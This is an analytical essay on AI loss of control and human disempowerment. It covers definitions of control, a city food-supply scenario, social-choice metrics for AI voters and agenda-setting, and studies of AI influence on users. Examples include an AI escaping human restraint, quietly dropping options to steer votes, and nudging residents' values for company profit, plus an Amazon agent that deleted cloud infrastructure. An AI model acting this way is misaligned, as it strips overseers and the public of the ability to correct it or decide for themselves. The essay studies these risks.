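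A reply published in 2023 argues that complete control is the wrong thing to discuss, because nobody wants it. Even a jealous husband who decides whom his wife may meet does not want to decide how often she blinks. People want considerable control, which is often acceptable when a role both justifies and limits it. A teacher may stop a pupil from smoking in class but may not make him befriend a classmate he can't stand. Similarly, someone might properly check that an emotional-support robot is safe, but not order it to hurt people or destroy itself.

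This is a good defence of limited control, but many of the roles it relies on eventually end. Employees can resign and pupils leave school, whereas an AI person that could never leave its owner's service would be more like a slave. A permanent human monopoly on power over such beings would be hard to justify. But there are compromises between that monopoly and the handover Barnett describes. For example, AI systems could own property and run their own affairs while humans kept a veto over laws that affect human lives. The moral status of AI systems supports that arrangement at least as well as it supports leaving humans with almost no say.

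### Three reasons to value human control

People might want humans to stay in control because it protects human interests, because it protects good values, or because governing oneself matters whatever the results.

A well-run AI civilisation could protect human interests better than humans do. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* describes humans as selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, and argues that it could be a grave mistake not to hand control to aligned AI. If AI systems look after the potter's health and safety better than any human government would, he has no complaint about that. But control also let people change an arrangement that went wrong. Without it, they need some assurance that the civilisation will still be well run in three hundred years.

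Human control has often failed to protect good values. Barnett (2023) warns in *AI alignment shouldn't be conflated with AI moral achievement* that people with perfectly obedient AI might cause vast suffering to satisfy their own preferences, as they already do to animals. People might even find that AI systems work better if those systems can suffer. A civilisation of kind and wise AI systems would be better than that. A commenter on *Alignment and succession the ideology of successionism* thinks it would be crazy to replace everyone with copies of an existing Claude model, which could not sustain themselves. But the commenter can imagine people coming to admire a much later model for its compassion and intelligence.

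A peaceful handover is hard to get right because nobody has a finished list of good values. If Europeans in 1700 had handed the future to successors who faithfully followed their values, those successors would have preserved slavery. People corrected that mistake partly by arguing with one another. AI systems might argue better than people do, but they could then arrive at values that nobody alive today would recognise, and humans might not be able to tell whether the change was progress.

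Good results are not enough for someone who values self-determination for its own sake. A country governed well by its neighbour still lacks independence, and its people may want independence even if it leaves them worse off in other ways. However, self-determination does not require control over everything. Icelanders govern Iceland and have little influence over the rest of the world, but few people think this makes them less self-governing. If humans kept authority over their own towns and laws, as they do in Bales's galaxy case, it is not obvious that self-determination would entitle them to direct what AI systems did elsewhere. They would have a stronger claim over decisions that also affected them, for instance if the systems' activities would change the Earth's climate. And if humans governed themselves only because the AI systems permitted it, a republican would still say that they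 were dominated.

People might also give up control by choice. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) warns that an ideology of surrendering humanity's goals to AI could soon spread, and mentions Way of the Future, a 2015 attempt to found a religion that worshipped an AI godhead. It notes that people have long believed that many of their goals came from gods. Believers received those goals through priests and texts, and later generations could reinterpret them, but an AI ruler could correct their interpretations. A free vote to hand power to such a ruler would be an act of self-determination, but if nobody could ever reverse it, people would lose the ability to determine their own future.

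### The influence of humans and the influence of their values

A 2026 essay on how societies disempower people defines disempowerment broadly, as either humans or the values they endorse losing causal influence over decisions and the direction of society. One loss can happen without the other. Humans run the meat industry, but according to the essay, market forces have cut it off from people's concern for animals. In the opposite case, AI systems run everything and act on values people hold, but nobody can affect what the systems do.

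Whether humans still have influence in that second case depends on what would have happened if they had wanted something else. Suppose the AI systems protect forests because people trained them to, and would have protected deserts if people had cared more about deserts. Those people then influence the outcome, as the founder of a charity does after her death. But if the systems worked out the value of forests for themselves and happen to agree with us, human values prevail without any human influence. Either way, the potter's granddaughter can't change the policy if she changes her mind about forests.

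Nyholm divides control over something into several elements: it follows one's values, and one understands it, can monitor it, can intervene in what it does, and can change or stop it. This division helps explain why people describe the world after a peaceful handover so differently. People in that world might have the first element in full and none of the others. In that sense, aligned AI could increase people's "effective control", as *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* claims, while leaving them unable to alter anything.

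This should satisfy someone who cares only about the forests, but not someone who thinks that people must be able to reconsider their values. Using one word for both losses can hide that their remedies may conflict. For example, giving people more say over farming might lead to better treatment of animals or to cheaper meat. The essay expresses uncertainty about how bad a loss of human influence would be if people freely chose AI partners, advisers and entertainment, though it still counts this as a loss of some kind of power.

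### Before and after such systems exist

As in the galaxy case, judgements about a handover can depend on when people make them. Bales imagines a mixed society in which AI systems have moral status and outnumber humans. Once that society exists, it might be just for the AI systems to have most of the influence. That doesn't mean people should want this outcome while they are still deciding whether to create the systems. A couple may decide against a fourth child because they could not give four children enough attention, but if they do have her, they can't treat her as less important than the other three. Similarly, people might wrong nobody by not building AI systems that would deserve most of the votes, but they might wrong the systems by building them and then refusing them a vote.

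This is a serious problem for the comparison with the aristocracy. The tenants and factory workers already existed, so an aristocrat who kept them out of politics was wronging actual people. Barnett's argument is therefore stronger for people who already live alongside sentient AI systems than for people who are choosing whether to make them.

Some utilitarians will not accept the distinction. If a world is better for containing more happy lives, there is a reason to create flourishing AI systems even when none exist yet, and even if humans would lose some influence. It may also be hard to tell when the first AI system with a claim to power has been created. Companies release one model after another, and if each is slightly more like a person than the last, people may not realize that they owe AI systems a large share of influence until those systems already outnumber them.

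## Control understood as setting and achieving goals

People in a well-run AI civilisation might get everything they want but be unable to change how it is run. Whether they would be in control depends on what control means. Ze Shen Chin, Maurice Chiodo, Dennis Müller and Coleman Snell complain in *Reframing AI Loss of Control* that even people who write at length about losing control rarely say what they mean by it. Most writers mean control of the AI itself. For example, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, describe situations in which human oversight fails to constrain an autonomous AI system. Chin and colleagues think people care more about whether they can do what they want. Controlling the AI may not be enough for that, just as a farmer with complete control of his fields and a good harvest will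 still go hungry if he can't cook.

Control can be defined as the ability to "set plausibly attainable goals that are not a foregone conclusion" and to achieve them reliably. A goal is a state of the world that someone wants, or a set of such states. Travelling faster than light does not qualify because it is not attainable. Someone who gets rich from a lottery ticket was not in control, because the win was due to luck. Humanity does not control the sunrise either, because it will happen whatever anyone does. How likely success must be for someone to have control depends on the goal and the circumstances.

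Chin and colleagues call whoever sets the goals an entity, which can be a person, a company, a country or a loose community such as the world's mathematicians, and they call the means of achieving a goal a system. They also express the idea as a function, *f*(*g*, *s*), which returns "yes" if *g* is a plausible goal and *s* is a system that can reliably achieve it. An entity is in control of a particular goal if it has a system available for which the function returns "yes". It is in control in general if it only ever chooses goals and systems for which the function returns "yes".

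Some social theorists reply that controlling a society is impossible, because outsiders can only disturb a political system, not command it. They recommend shaping its conditions instead. Chin and colleagues answer that shaping conditions is one way of achieving goals. It can therefore be a form of control, just as a shepherd with a good dog can control a flock without controlling each sheep.

### Four conditions and a city's food

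Suppose a city council wants every district to have affordable fresh food, with a reserve that would last three weeks. An AI system predicts demand, buys from farms and importers, and sends out the trucks. By the standard of Chin and colleagues, the council must meet four conditions to control the food supply.

To be in control, the council must be able to set goals and reset them. Goals form a hierarchy, from ideals, such as nobody going hungry, down to Tuesday's deliveries, and people often have to change the lower ones to achieve the higher ones. A traveller who refuses to leave a blocked road will miss his flight and lose his holiday. Suppose that after a drought the council wants to store potatoes instead of wheat in its reserve, but the supplier built the AI around wheat and changing it would cost more than the city can pay. The AI may run perfectly and still be pursuing last year's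 goal. A council can also reset its goals badly. If the AI miscounts the stock in one warehouse and the alarmed council seizes every private warehouse in the city, importers may stop sending food, and the small error may lead to a famine.

The council also needs a working control loop, in which its system senses what is happening, decides what to do, intervenes, and then senses the effects. Each step can fail. If the AI estimates demand from phone orders, it will miss pensioners who pay cash at market stalls, and the stalls will get too little food. If frightened residents stockpile food, the AI may mistake this for ordinary demand and restock their shops by emptying others nearby, which spreads the panic. The AI may also make the right decision but deliver the milk two days late.

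Requisite variety, the third condition, comes from W. Ross Ashby's *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956). Variety here means a range of possible events or responses. Under Ashby's law, a system can keep conditions as they should be only if it has enough responses to deal with disturbances from its surroundings. A heating system too weak for a blizzard lacks requisite variety, and so does a powerful one that checks the temperature once a year. The city's AI might find a way round one closed road but have no plan for a flood that closes the port and eleven roads.

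Chin and colleagues distinguish what a system can do (its intrinsic variety) from what it will do (its effective variety). The city may own forty old vans that could get through the water, but the AI's software lists only contracted trucks, so the AI never sends the vans, and buying more of them would not help.

AI can reduce the variety of responses its users can make. In an experiment that Chin and colleagues cite, people practised fractions with an AI assistant and then lost it without warning. They solved 57 per cent of the test problems, compared with 73 per cent for people who had never had it. The payments company Klarna replaced much of its customer service with an AI that answered routine questions in under two minutes. Service got worse in unusual cases, and the company began hiring people again. Klarna could learn little about variety from average performance, because most days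 are ordinary. Similarly, a city whose buyers have forgotten how to bargain with farmers might not notice until the software fails.

Finally, the goals of the system's parts must be sufficiently aligned, meaning that pursuing one helps to achieve the others, or at least does not hinder them. Suppose one program buys food at the lowest price per kilo and another plans routes that use the least fuel. The hillside district takes a lot of fuel to reach, so it gets one delivery a week, and the cheap tomatoes arrive soft. The council then misses its own target even though both programs meet theirs.

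Alignment and variety can conflict. If the council makes every shopkeeper follow the AI's plan exactly, nobody will hoard, but during the flood the rule may also stop shopkeepers from seeking help outside the plan, such as by calling a cousin who has a boat.

One failure can also fit several conditions, as Chin and colleagues say of the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986. A rubber seal could not cope with the cold, which is a lack of variety, but NASA was also under pressure to launch often, a goal that conflicted with launching safely. The four conditions are therefore more useful as a checklist for finding remedies than for sorting failures into kinds. They also make the theory hard to refute, since almost any mishap will fit one of them in hindsight.

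### Losing control when no AI gains it

During the flood, the council loses control of the food supply and the AI gains nothing. Chin and colleagues give a real example from December 2025, when an AI agent at Amazon deleted and rebuilt part of the company's cloud service, causing an outage of more than 13 hours. Many people could lose control this way at once. Three companies supplied about 88 per cent of businesses' paid access to language models in late 2025, so a fault at one of them could stop work at thousands of firms.

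Bales's two repaired arguments both begin with AI systems that gain power. If Chin and colleagues are right, people can also lose control when AI systems are merely unreliable, or when machines produce large amounts of nonsense. Courts, for instance, may have to spend days disproving evidence that took seconds to fake.

Control also depends on which agent and which level of goals we consider. When the *Titanic* sank, the captain lost his ship and his life. Some passengers lost their luggage and arrived late, but still achieved their higher goal of reaching America alive. In the city, the trucking company may fulfil its contract and the mayor may win re-election while a mother on the hillside can't buy milk.

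For the same reason, delegation is not always a loss of control overall. A council that lets the AI choose the routes gives up control of the routes, but it may gain control over whether people eat. One agent can also gain control at another's expense, as when a government restricts what voters may say about it.

### Control of an AI system or of what people care about

Other researchers define loss of control much more narrowly. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) defines it as developers no longer being able to reliably predict or steer an AI system. The paper covers only systems that actively seek power, not cases in which people hand decisions over. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes AI systems that operate outside anyone's control, where regaining control is impossible or extremely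 costly. It treats "passive" loss of control, which comes from relying on AI too much, separately. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* includes passive loss in its main definition.

The definitions give different verdicts on the city:

| What happens | Uuk and colleagues | *International AI Safety Report 2026* | Chin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI follows its instructions, but a flood defeats the plan | No loss of control | No loss of control | The council loses control of the food supply |
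| The AI escapes all human restraint but still delivers the food the council asks for | Loss of control | Loss of control | The council may keep control of the food supply |
| The council has relied on the AI for so long that it can't judge or change the plans | Outside the study | Passive loss of control | The council can't reset its goals |

As with the AI systems that protect forests, the second case depends on what the AI would do if people wanted something else. The council keeps control only if it would get potatoes when it asked for them. Oversight of an AI is therefore different from control over the things people care about, but people who lose oversight will often lose that control too. The difference also matters for Nyholm's worry about mastery over artificial persons, because a city could control its food supply without being any AI's master.

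Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025) notes that Chinese writing also lacks an established definition of losing control of AI, so it begins with control. It suggests borrowing two tests from international law. A state has "overall control" of an armed group if it pays for the group and also organises or plans its operations. It has "effective control" of a particular act only if it ordered that act. By analogy, the council could have overall control of the AI without having ordered any particular purchase.

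The narrow definitions are easier to investigate. Uuk and colleagues assessed 19 studies of eight properties, such as deception and self-replication, and judged that the evidence made loss of control "weakly plausible". They were rating the quality of evidence about models released up to mid-2025, not estimating a probability. Nobody could survey everyone's ability to achieve their goals in the same way. Chin and colleagues accept that people lose some control whenever they miss a train, and an emergency team could not respond to everything covered by a definition this broad. A policy specialist quoted in *Signals in the Noise* (2026) already complains that the term covers a "very wide spectrum". The narrow meaning is more practical for an emergency team or a company testing its own model. But a city could pass every test of oversight while people on its hillside went without milk, so finding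 out what people have lost requires the broader meaning.

### A city that wants only what it gets

The broader definition has a problem when people's goals change. Suppose that twenty years later the AI offers thirty meals and brings any of them within fifteen minutes. Residents used to cook, quarrel about farmland and open restaurants, most of which failed. Now everyone wants one of the thirty meals and gets it.

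The residents choose and order their meals, so they set a goal at noon, achieve it by a quarter past, and can have soup tomorrow instead of rice. If the meals came whatever they did, they would not be in control of dinner, just as they don't control the sunrise. The general version of the definition even works in their favour, because it counts an entity as in control if it only ever chooses goals it can reliably achieve. Taken literally, this means that people could regain control by wanting less, and that a city that asks for soup is more in control than one whose residents keep opening restaurants that fail.

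The resetting condition prevents this result if it also covers goals that people do not currently have. If the AI had bought every flour mill and supplied only its own kitchens, residents who decided to open a bakery would fail. The city would then have lost control over part of its life, even if nobody had yet tried to bake or complained. Chin and colleagues support this reading by counting an inability to set goals in one area as a partial loss. They also observe that people who grow richer start to want things that once seemed unthinkable. Presumably people whose means shrink can stop wanting things, and so acquire adaptive preferences.

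If flour is cheap and permits are easy to get, the residents meet the condition. They may like the meals, or nobody under forty may have seen anyone make bread, so that opening a bakery never occurs to them. If being unable to think of a goal counted as being unable to set it, everyone would lack control in countless ways. The resetting condition therefore excludes a population whose options have closed, but not one that has lost interest in options that are still open.

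### Goals that the AI has shaped

Suppose the company behind the AI earns more when people stop cooking. For ten years its assistants praise ready meals, mention kitchen fires and introduce residents to new friends who never cook. Eventually most people find home cooking dirty and vote to turn the city's allotments into warehouses, and the city clears the allotments on schedule.

AI already influences what people think, though less dramatically. Chin and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment with about 5,000 users of the social network X, in which switching on the algorithmic feed made users' political attitudes more conservative. The change persisted after they switched it off.

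The resetting condition doesn't exclude the allotment case, because the company's influence worked by getting the residents to reset their goals. The alignment condition covers part of the problem. Chin and colleagues treat a gradual change of goals as a failure if the new goals are unattainable or threaten higher ones, and they note that such a change can feel like an authentic preference. One of their examples is Jaswant Singh Chail, who went to the Queen's residence with a crossbow in 2021 after an AI companion had encouraged his plan to kill her. If the city's residents still value self-reliance, closing the allotments works against an ideal they hold, and they have lost some control. But if ten years of persuasion have changed that ideal too, all their goals fit together again and they meet every condition, so they appear more in control the more thoroughly the AI has changed their values.

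The city's abandoning the goals its residents had ten years ago is not enough to show that those residents lost control, since a town that gives up bear-baiting also abandons the goals of its earlier inhabitants. Chin and colleagues suggest that people write down their goals before they use AI heavily and review them regularly without its help. This would show whether someone's goals had changed, but not whether good reasons or manipulation had changed them.

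The company set out to change what people wanted and succeeded, so it was in control of that goal. But several parties can be in control at once, so this does not prove that the residents lost control.

Chin and colleagues accept that control implies nothing about the "goodness" of goals. Yet they criticise feeds that promote what people would not endorse on reflection, and they end by hoping for a world in which people can set "goals we endorse". Their definition and four conditions don't mention endorsement, which is part of theories of autonomy such as Frankfurt's. Endorsement is not enough here, because the residents now endorse their dislike of cooking. Dworkin's further requirement, that manipulation did not produce the endorsement, is needed.

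So autonomy needs a separate standard. Applying it would mean finding out how the residents came to despise cooking, whether they could hear the other side, and whether they would change their minds if they learned what the company earned from their opinion. Keeping this standard separate from control lets an engineer work out why the hillside has no milk without first deciding whether people's wish for milk is really their own. But the council can't prove that its citizens govern themselves just by showing that the city reliably gets what it votes for.

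## Collective decisions with AI among the deciders

A city council can gain or lose control because it has members, a voting rule and staff who carry out its decisions. Humanity has none of these, so it may not be the kind of thing that can have power. This is an objection to every warning that humanity will lose power.

The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit hold that a group can be an agent in its own right. As *A Constitutive Account Of Group Agency* (2016) explains, they require any agent to have representations of the world, such as beliefs, and motives, such as desires, and to be able to process both and act on them. A trade union can meet these conditions because it keeps records of what its members earn, has a wage target, and can call a strike through its committee if an offer falls short. List (2021) also counts corporations, courts and states as group agents.

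Humanity does not seem to be a collective agent. Eight billion people contradict one another, and no institution can settle on a single view for all of them and then act on it. The philosopher Toby Ord, writing for the World Economic Forum (2020), accepts that "humanity is not a coherent agent", but adds that people in every collective agent disagree and compete. In *Abilities and Obligations*, Collins counts a group as an agent if there is a commitment to reaching a consistent set of beliefs and preferences, even if the group hasn't reached one yet. A divided union has that commitment, but humanity does not, and Collins says all theorists agree that humanity is not an agent.

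But a group can have abilities without being an agent. If Hannah can play the piano and Jane can play the flute, they can play a duet, even if they have never met. A mob can storm a building that no member could storm alone, even though nobody speaks for it. Collins thinks we should credit the group with such an ability because the result depends on how the members' actions fit together, and because the ability can survive when some members are replaced. A pill's ability to cure a headache is different because the pill's ingredients have no intentions.

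So humanity can lose power-to. Collins thinks humanity probably has the ability to limit global warming now, but people would lose it if machines ran every power station and factory and no combination of people could stop or redirect them. People can also lose a joint ability while each keeps their individual ones. If an AI system filtered messages so that discontented workers never found one another, each worker could still stop work, but they could no longer strike together.

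Collins thinks that humanity cannot have obligations, because only something that makes decisions can have them. If that is right, humanity has no duty to prevent its own disempowerment, and any such duty falls on individuals and on organised groups such as states and companies.

### Decisive coalitions

Joint power is easiest to measure where a group has a rule for making decisions. In *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, a report for the American research organisation RAND, Moon and Boudreaux (2026) use social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups turn their members' preferences into a collective choice. This approach requires only the members' preferences and a rule for combining them, so the group doesn't need to have a mind of its own.

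The central idea is the decisive coalition. A coalition is decisive for one option over another if the collective choice favours that option whenever every member of the coalition prefers it, whatever the others want. A decisive coalition is minimal if it would stop being decisive when any one member left. On a council of five that decides by majority, any four councillors form a decisive coalition, but not a minimal one, because three are enough.

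Moon and Boudreaux propose three metrics based on decisive coalitions, the groups that can settle a choice. The first is the distribution of these coalitions, which shows how widely the power to decide is spread. The second is minimal coalition size, the number of deciders who have to agree. The third is composition, which covers who the deciders are and, in particular, how many are human.

They also describe three pathways by which AI reduces human agency. Human disenfranchisement means fewer humans have deciding roles, a narrower sense than Bales's, in which humanity loses its influence over civilisation. AI enfranchisement means AI systems gain deciding power. AI agenda control means AI systems shape which options reach the humans who decide. A bank could take any of these pathways by letting software approve loans without review, giving it a vote on the credit committee, or letting it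 choose which applications the committee sees.

### Five humans and four AI voters

In an invented example of how the metrics work, five councillors decide by majority, so any three of them form a minimal decisive coalition. There are 10 ways to choose three people from five, which gives 10 minimal coalitions, all made up only of humans.

The city then gives votes to four AI systems and keeps majority rule. A proposal now needs five votes out of nine, and there are 126 ways to choose five voters from nine:

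| Humans in the coalition | AI systems in the coalition | Minimal coalitions (illustration only) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 20 |
| 3 | 2 | 60 |
| 2 | 3 | 40 |
| 1 | 4 | 5 |

The councillors used to have ten ways to pass a proposal without AI support. Now they have one, which is to agree unanimously. The AI systems have only four votes, so they can't pass anything alone.

Minimal coalition size has risen from three to five. This figure has to be read together with the coalitions' composition, because on its own it might suggest that power is now more widely shared. The change also looks small for any one councillor, who used to belong to 6 of the 10 minimal coalitions (60 per cent) and now belongs to 70 of the 126 (56 per cent). Most of the power the councillors have lost is power they held as a group.

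These figures assume that the nine voters act independently. If the four AI systems were copies of one model, they might always vote the same way. There would then be six minimal coalitions: the four AI systems with any one of the five councillors, and the five councillors together. If each councillor voted by tossing a coin, the AI systems would get their way 31 times out of 32, losing only when all five councillors voted against them. Anyone who applies the metrics therefore needs to know how the AI systems behave as well as how many votes they have.

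A fall in human power on these metrics is not necessarily unjust, because some future AI systems may deserve a share of power. One candidate is Emma, an AI imagined in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025), who has a mind much like an ordinary adult's but no say in the rules she lives under. If the city gave Emma a vote, the human share of power would fall, just as men's share of the electorate fell when women won the vote. The metrics can measure this change, but not whether the humans were entitled to the power they lost.

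### When AI picks the options

Now suppose that the AI systems have no votes. The five councillors must decide what to build on an empty plot, and they rank the proposals as follows:

| Illustration only | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asha and Boris | Market | Clinic | Library |
| Clare | Clinic | Library | Market |
| Dan and Ewa | Library | Market | Clinic |

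A city council has proposals for a clinic, a library and a market. An AI system assesses them and puts two to a vote of the five councillors. The clinic would beat the library by three votes to two, the library would beat the market by three to two, and the market would beat the clinic by four to one. The AI can therefore bring about any of the three results by leaving out one proposal, without voting or lying. If it leaves out the market, the city gets a clinic, although four of the five councillors preferred a market.

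This works because the majority's preferences form a cycle, which the Marquis de Condorcet described in 1785. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) shows that the order of votes can then change the outcome even if every proposal is considered. If the council first compares the clinic with the library and then puts the winner against the market, it will build a market. If it starts with the library and the market, it will build a clinic. Richard McKelvey proved in 1976 that when policies differ in several respects, whoever sets the order of votes can usually lead a majority from any policy to any other.

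An AI can also control the agenda when preferences don't form a circle, by discarding a proposal that all five councillors would have liked best. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), an interview about the model, Boudreaux calls agenda control "practically invisible", because people never learn about the options the AI has excluded.

The metrics measure agenda control only if whoever applies them treats choosing the options as part of the decision. If they count only votes on the listed proposals, there are still 10 minimal coalitions of three councillors. But a proposal succeeds only if the AI lists it and three councillors vote for it. Counting both steps gives 10 minimal coalitions, each made up of the AI and three councillors, so no entirely human coalition can pass a proposal.

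If three councillors can add a proposal, all-human coalitions become possible again, but this helps only if someone thinks of the market. Voting records don't include the proposals the AI rejected, so an investigator would need a sample of them and people to judge them independently. Moon and Boudreaux recommend that researchers develop benchmarks for detecting when AI systems shape the alternatives that reach human decision-makers. A fair comparison would also include whoever chose the options before the AI did. A human clerk can withhold a proposal too, but councillors can question and replace the clerk.

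### The end state and Arrow's theorem

Moon and Boudreaux identify a terminal state of the loss of agency, in which a single minimal coalition is decisive for all choices. This resembles a famous result in social choice theory that the economist Kenneth Arrow published in 1951. Arrow listed five conditions that a procedure for combining preferences might meet:

- It can handle any preferences that people might have.
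- It always produces a ranking of the options, possibly with ties, and never a circle.
- If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the group.
- The group's ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two.
- There is no dictator, meaning a person whose preferences the group's ranking always follows.

Arrow proved that no procedure meets all five conditions when there are more than two options. Any procedure that meets the four conditions other than non-dictatorship therefore has a dictator, a decisive coalition of one.

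The councillors' preferences show why. Under majority rule, Asha, Boris and Clare are decisive, and all three prefer the clinic to the library. Clare, Dan and Ewa are also decisive, and all three prefer the library to the market. A ranking without a circle must then place the clinic above the market, as Clare prefers, even though the other four councillors prefer the market to the clinic. Proofs of the theorem extend this reasoning to other options and coalitions to show that one person decides everything. Majority rule avoids giving Clare this power because it allows circles.

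The philosopher Allan Gibbard allowed the group's ties to be inconsistent with one another but kept Arrow's other requirements. The only possible procedures are then oligarchies, in which a fixed subgroup gets its way whenever its members agree and each member can block everyone else. A dictatorship is an oligarchy with one member. The terminal state has a similar structure, because when there is only one minimal coalition, nobody can settle anything without all of its members.

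Arrow's theorem is about which procedures are possible, not how institutions change over time, so it gives no reason to think that adding AI voters moves a council towards dictatorship. The council of five humans and four AI systems has 126 minimal coalitions, so it is far from a dictatorship. Whether AI is moving real institutions in that direction is an empirical question.

The terminal state, as defined, need not involve AI. If five people make every decision unanimously, the only minimal coalition is all five of them, and it is decisive for every choice. They are therefore in the terminal state, even though each has a veto and none has lost power to a machine. A human dictator would also bring about the terminal state. The terminal state is a loss of human agency to AI only if AI systems make up the last coalition, or enough of it that humans can do nothing without them.

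### Could people regain power?

Moon and Boudreaux call the terminal state a "point of irreversibility". Boudreaux told RAND that people might not recover from it for three reasons. The AI systems would be in control and might not choose to give power back. People might have lost the skills to take over. And removing AI from so many institutions would be costly and complicated.

These reasons are plausible, but none follows from the number of coalitions. If one coalition decides everything, including who may vote, nobody else can change the arrangement within the rules, but its members can. The five people who need unanimity, for example, could agree to decide by majority. Outsiders can also break the rules, as people have done when they overthrew dictators who had the final say on everything. Whether a revolt against AI systems would succeed depends on weapons, skills and who controls the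 electricity, none of which appear in a list of coalitions.

People could also lose power permanently long before the terminal state, for instance if a parliament kept all its votes but the country could no longer run its electricity grid without AI or train anyone to do so. Sienicki and Sienicki use one quantity for how much meaningful influence humans have at a given time, on a scale from 0 to 1, and another for the probability that humans will keep or regain such influence after a serious failure. Counting coalitions can help estimate only the first.

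Moon and Boudreaux also recommend that organisations assess whether they could restore human decision-making, which would require preserving expertise and institutional knowledge. This recommendation addresses permanence more directly than the terminal state does. The council could test its ability to do this by running the city's food supply without AI for a week each year.

### Votes that follow the AI

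A human can hold the deciding vote and still cast it as an AI suggests. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested this with 50 practitioners of causal inference, the statistical study of cause and effect. Each of them analysed data with an AI agent and then recommended whether to expand a policy or end it. During the analysis, they faced decisions with two defensible answers. A coin toss, which the participants didn't know about, determined which answer the agent would favour, and the agent then made the best honest case for it.

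Participants chose the answer the agent favoured 86 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance. The agent's leanings on these analytical decisions alone predicted 82 per cent of the final recommendations, while always guessing the more common recommendation would have been right 61 per cent of the time. More than half the participants considered the recommendation more their own than the agent's. When asked to justify their choices, 77 per cent repeated the agent's arguments, but only 15 per cent mentioned the agent.

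Each participant had sole authority over the analysis, so counting coalitions would give one human decider and no AI. Yet coin tosses settled most of the choices. The agent argued honestly, and someone with no strong view may reasonably accept a good argument, so this is not evidence of manipulation. Herdagdelen and colleagues also chose decisions on which neither answer was wrong, so the result doesn't show that experts would accept a bad answer. But an AI with a consistent bias could shift thousands of such decisions in the same direction, and the people making them would mostly believe the decisions were their own.

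The underlying problem is that decisiveness depends on whose preferences match the outcome, not on who caused it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with Zelig, a committee member who has no opinions of his own and adopts those of whoever sits closest to him. On a committee of three, Zelig and his neighbour always form a majority, so Zelig always wins and counts as a dictator in Arrow's technical sense, even though he only copies his neighbour. A councillor who adopts the AI's opinion before each vote is in much the same position. She appears among the deciders because she has a vote, although the AI determines how she casts it.

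Boudreaux suggests to RAND some signs that would help detect this, including how often people override AI recommendations and how long they have to decide. A low override rate is hard to interpret, because people should seldom override an AI that is usually right. Randomising the AI's recommendations, as in the experiment, avoids this difficulty, but a council could do that only where either choice was acceptable.

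### Which humans decide

The number of humans in a coalition also does not measure how power is divided among them. If one woman owns 51 per cent of a company's shares and dismisses her fellow directors, she is the only minimal coalition, and that coalition is entirely human. Her position would be visible from the size and distribution of coalitions, but a measure of composition alone would give the company a perfect score.

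Moon and Boudreaux suggest that in high-stakes fields such as democratic government and military operations, policymakers should consider requiring a minimum number of humans in decisive coalitions. A minimum of one would have little effect in the example with four AI voters, because every minimal coalition there already includes a councillor. The four AI systems, if they vote together, would still need to win over only one councillor. The company's owner would also meet the requirement while using AI to run everything else. If AI mainly concentrates power in a few people, as one reader of Kulveit and colleagues expects, which humans are in the coalitions matters at least as much as how many.

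Formal votes can also hide inequality. Three of the five councillors might work for the same employer and vote as it wishes. They would have the same votes as before, but the employer could decide any question without sitting on the council. The metrics also could not show any loss for people like the farmer in Malawi, who belongs to no coalition in the companies that build AI or the governments that regulate them.

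## Conversations with AI assistants: accurate beliefs and authentic values

A councillor who adopts an AI system's opinion before each vote still has her vote, so counting votes and coalitions can't reveal the system's effect on her. One would have to read her conversations with it to see whether they misinformed her, changed what she cared about or led her to vote for something she didn't believe in. In *Who's in Charge?*, Mrinank Sharma, Miles McCain, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud looked for much the same effects in 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant. Sharma and McCain worked for Anthropic, and Douglas and Duvenaud had written with Kulveit about gradual disempowerment.

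### Beliefs, value judgements and actions

By the definition that Sharma and colleagues use, people are situationally disempowered insofar as:

1. what they believe about the world is false;
2. the value judgements they make don't reflect the values they really hold;
3. what they do, or what others do on their behalf, doesn't fit those values.

A conversation disempowers someone to the extent that it moves them in any of these directions. The researchers use "values" to mean lasting principles that guide many decisions, not passing preferences.

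Sharma and colleagues give the example of a woman deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An AI assistant might tell her that the land is degraded scrub when endangered species live there. Or she might know the facts and care about the forest, but the assistant might press her, without her noticing, into the view that economic needs come first. Or she might be clear about both the facts and her values but be short of time and ask the assistant to write her comment on the plan, and the comment might not express what she thinks. In this last case she can still write her own comments, so she has lost no ability. They still count it as disempowerment because they are interested in what happens to a person in a given situation.

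Situational disempowerment also doesn't depend on how good a person's situation is. A prisoner, a millionaire and a patient with a fatal illness have very different options, but each may understand their circumstances or be deceived about them. A man who values close friendship, understands his friends and makes time for them may still be lonely because they have moved abroad. He is not situationally disempowered, even though the world doesn't match his values.

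Losing a skill doesn't necessarily disempower someone. A sailor who has GPS and forgets how to navigate by the stars is no worse at seeing the world accurately or acting on her values. Deference doesn't necessarily disempower people either, since children properly follow their parents' guidance and adults sometimes choose to let someone else decide. It does so only if it leads them to hold false beliefs, make inauthentic judgements or act in ways that don't fit their values.

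### How models graded the conversations

A transcript seldom shows what the user values or does next, so the researchers mostly measured disempowerment *potential*. They explain the term with the example of a doctor, who controls her patient's access to medicines and much of what he knows about his own health. Every consultation therefore has this potential, but it becomes actual disempowerment only if she acts against what he considers his interests.

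The conversations took place between 12 and 19 December 2025. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, screened them and kept about 7 per cent, removing mainly technical work and simple factual questions. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, graded each remaining conversation as none, mild, moderate or severe for three kinds of disempowerment potential. It also graded four factors that might make harm more likely: treating the AI as an authority, emotional attachment to it, dependence on it, and the user's vulnerability. To protect privacy, the researchers read summaries of groups of similar conversations.

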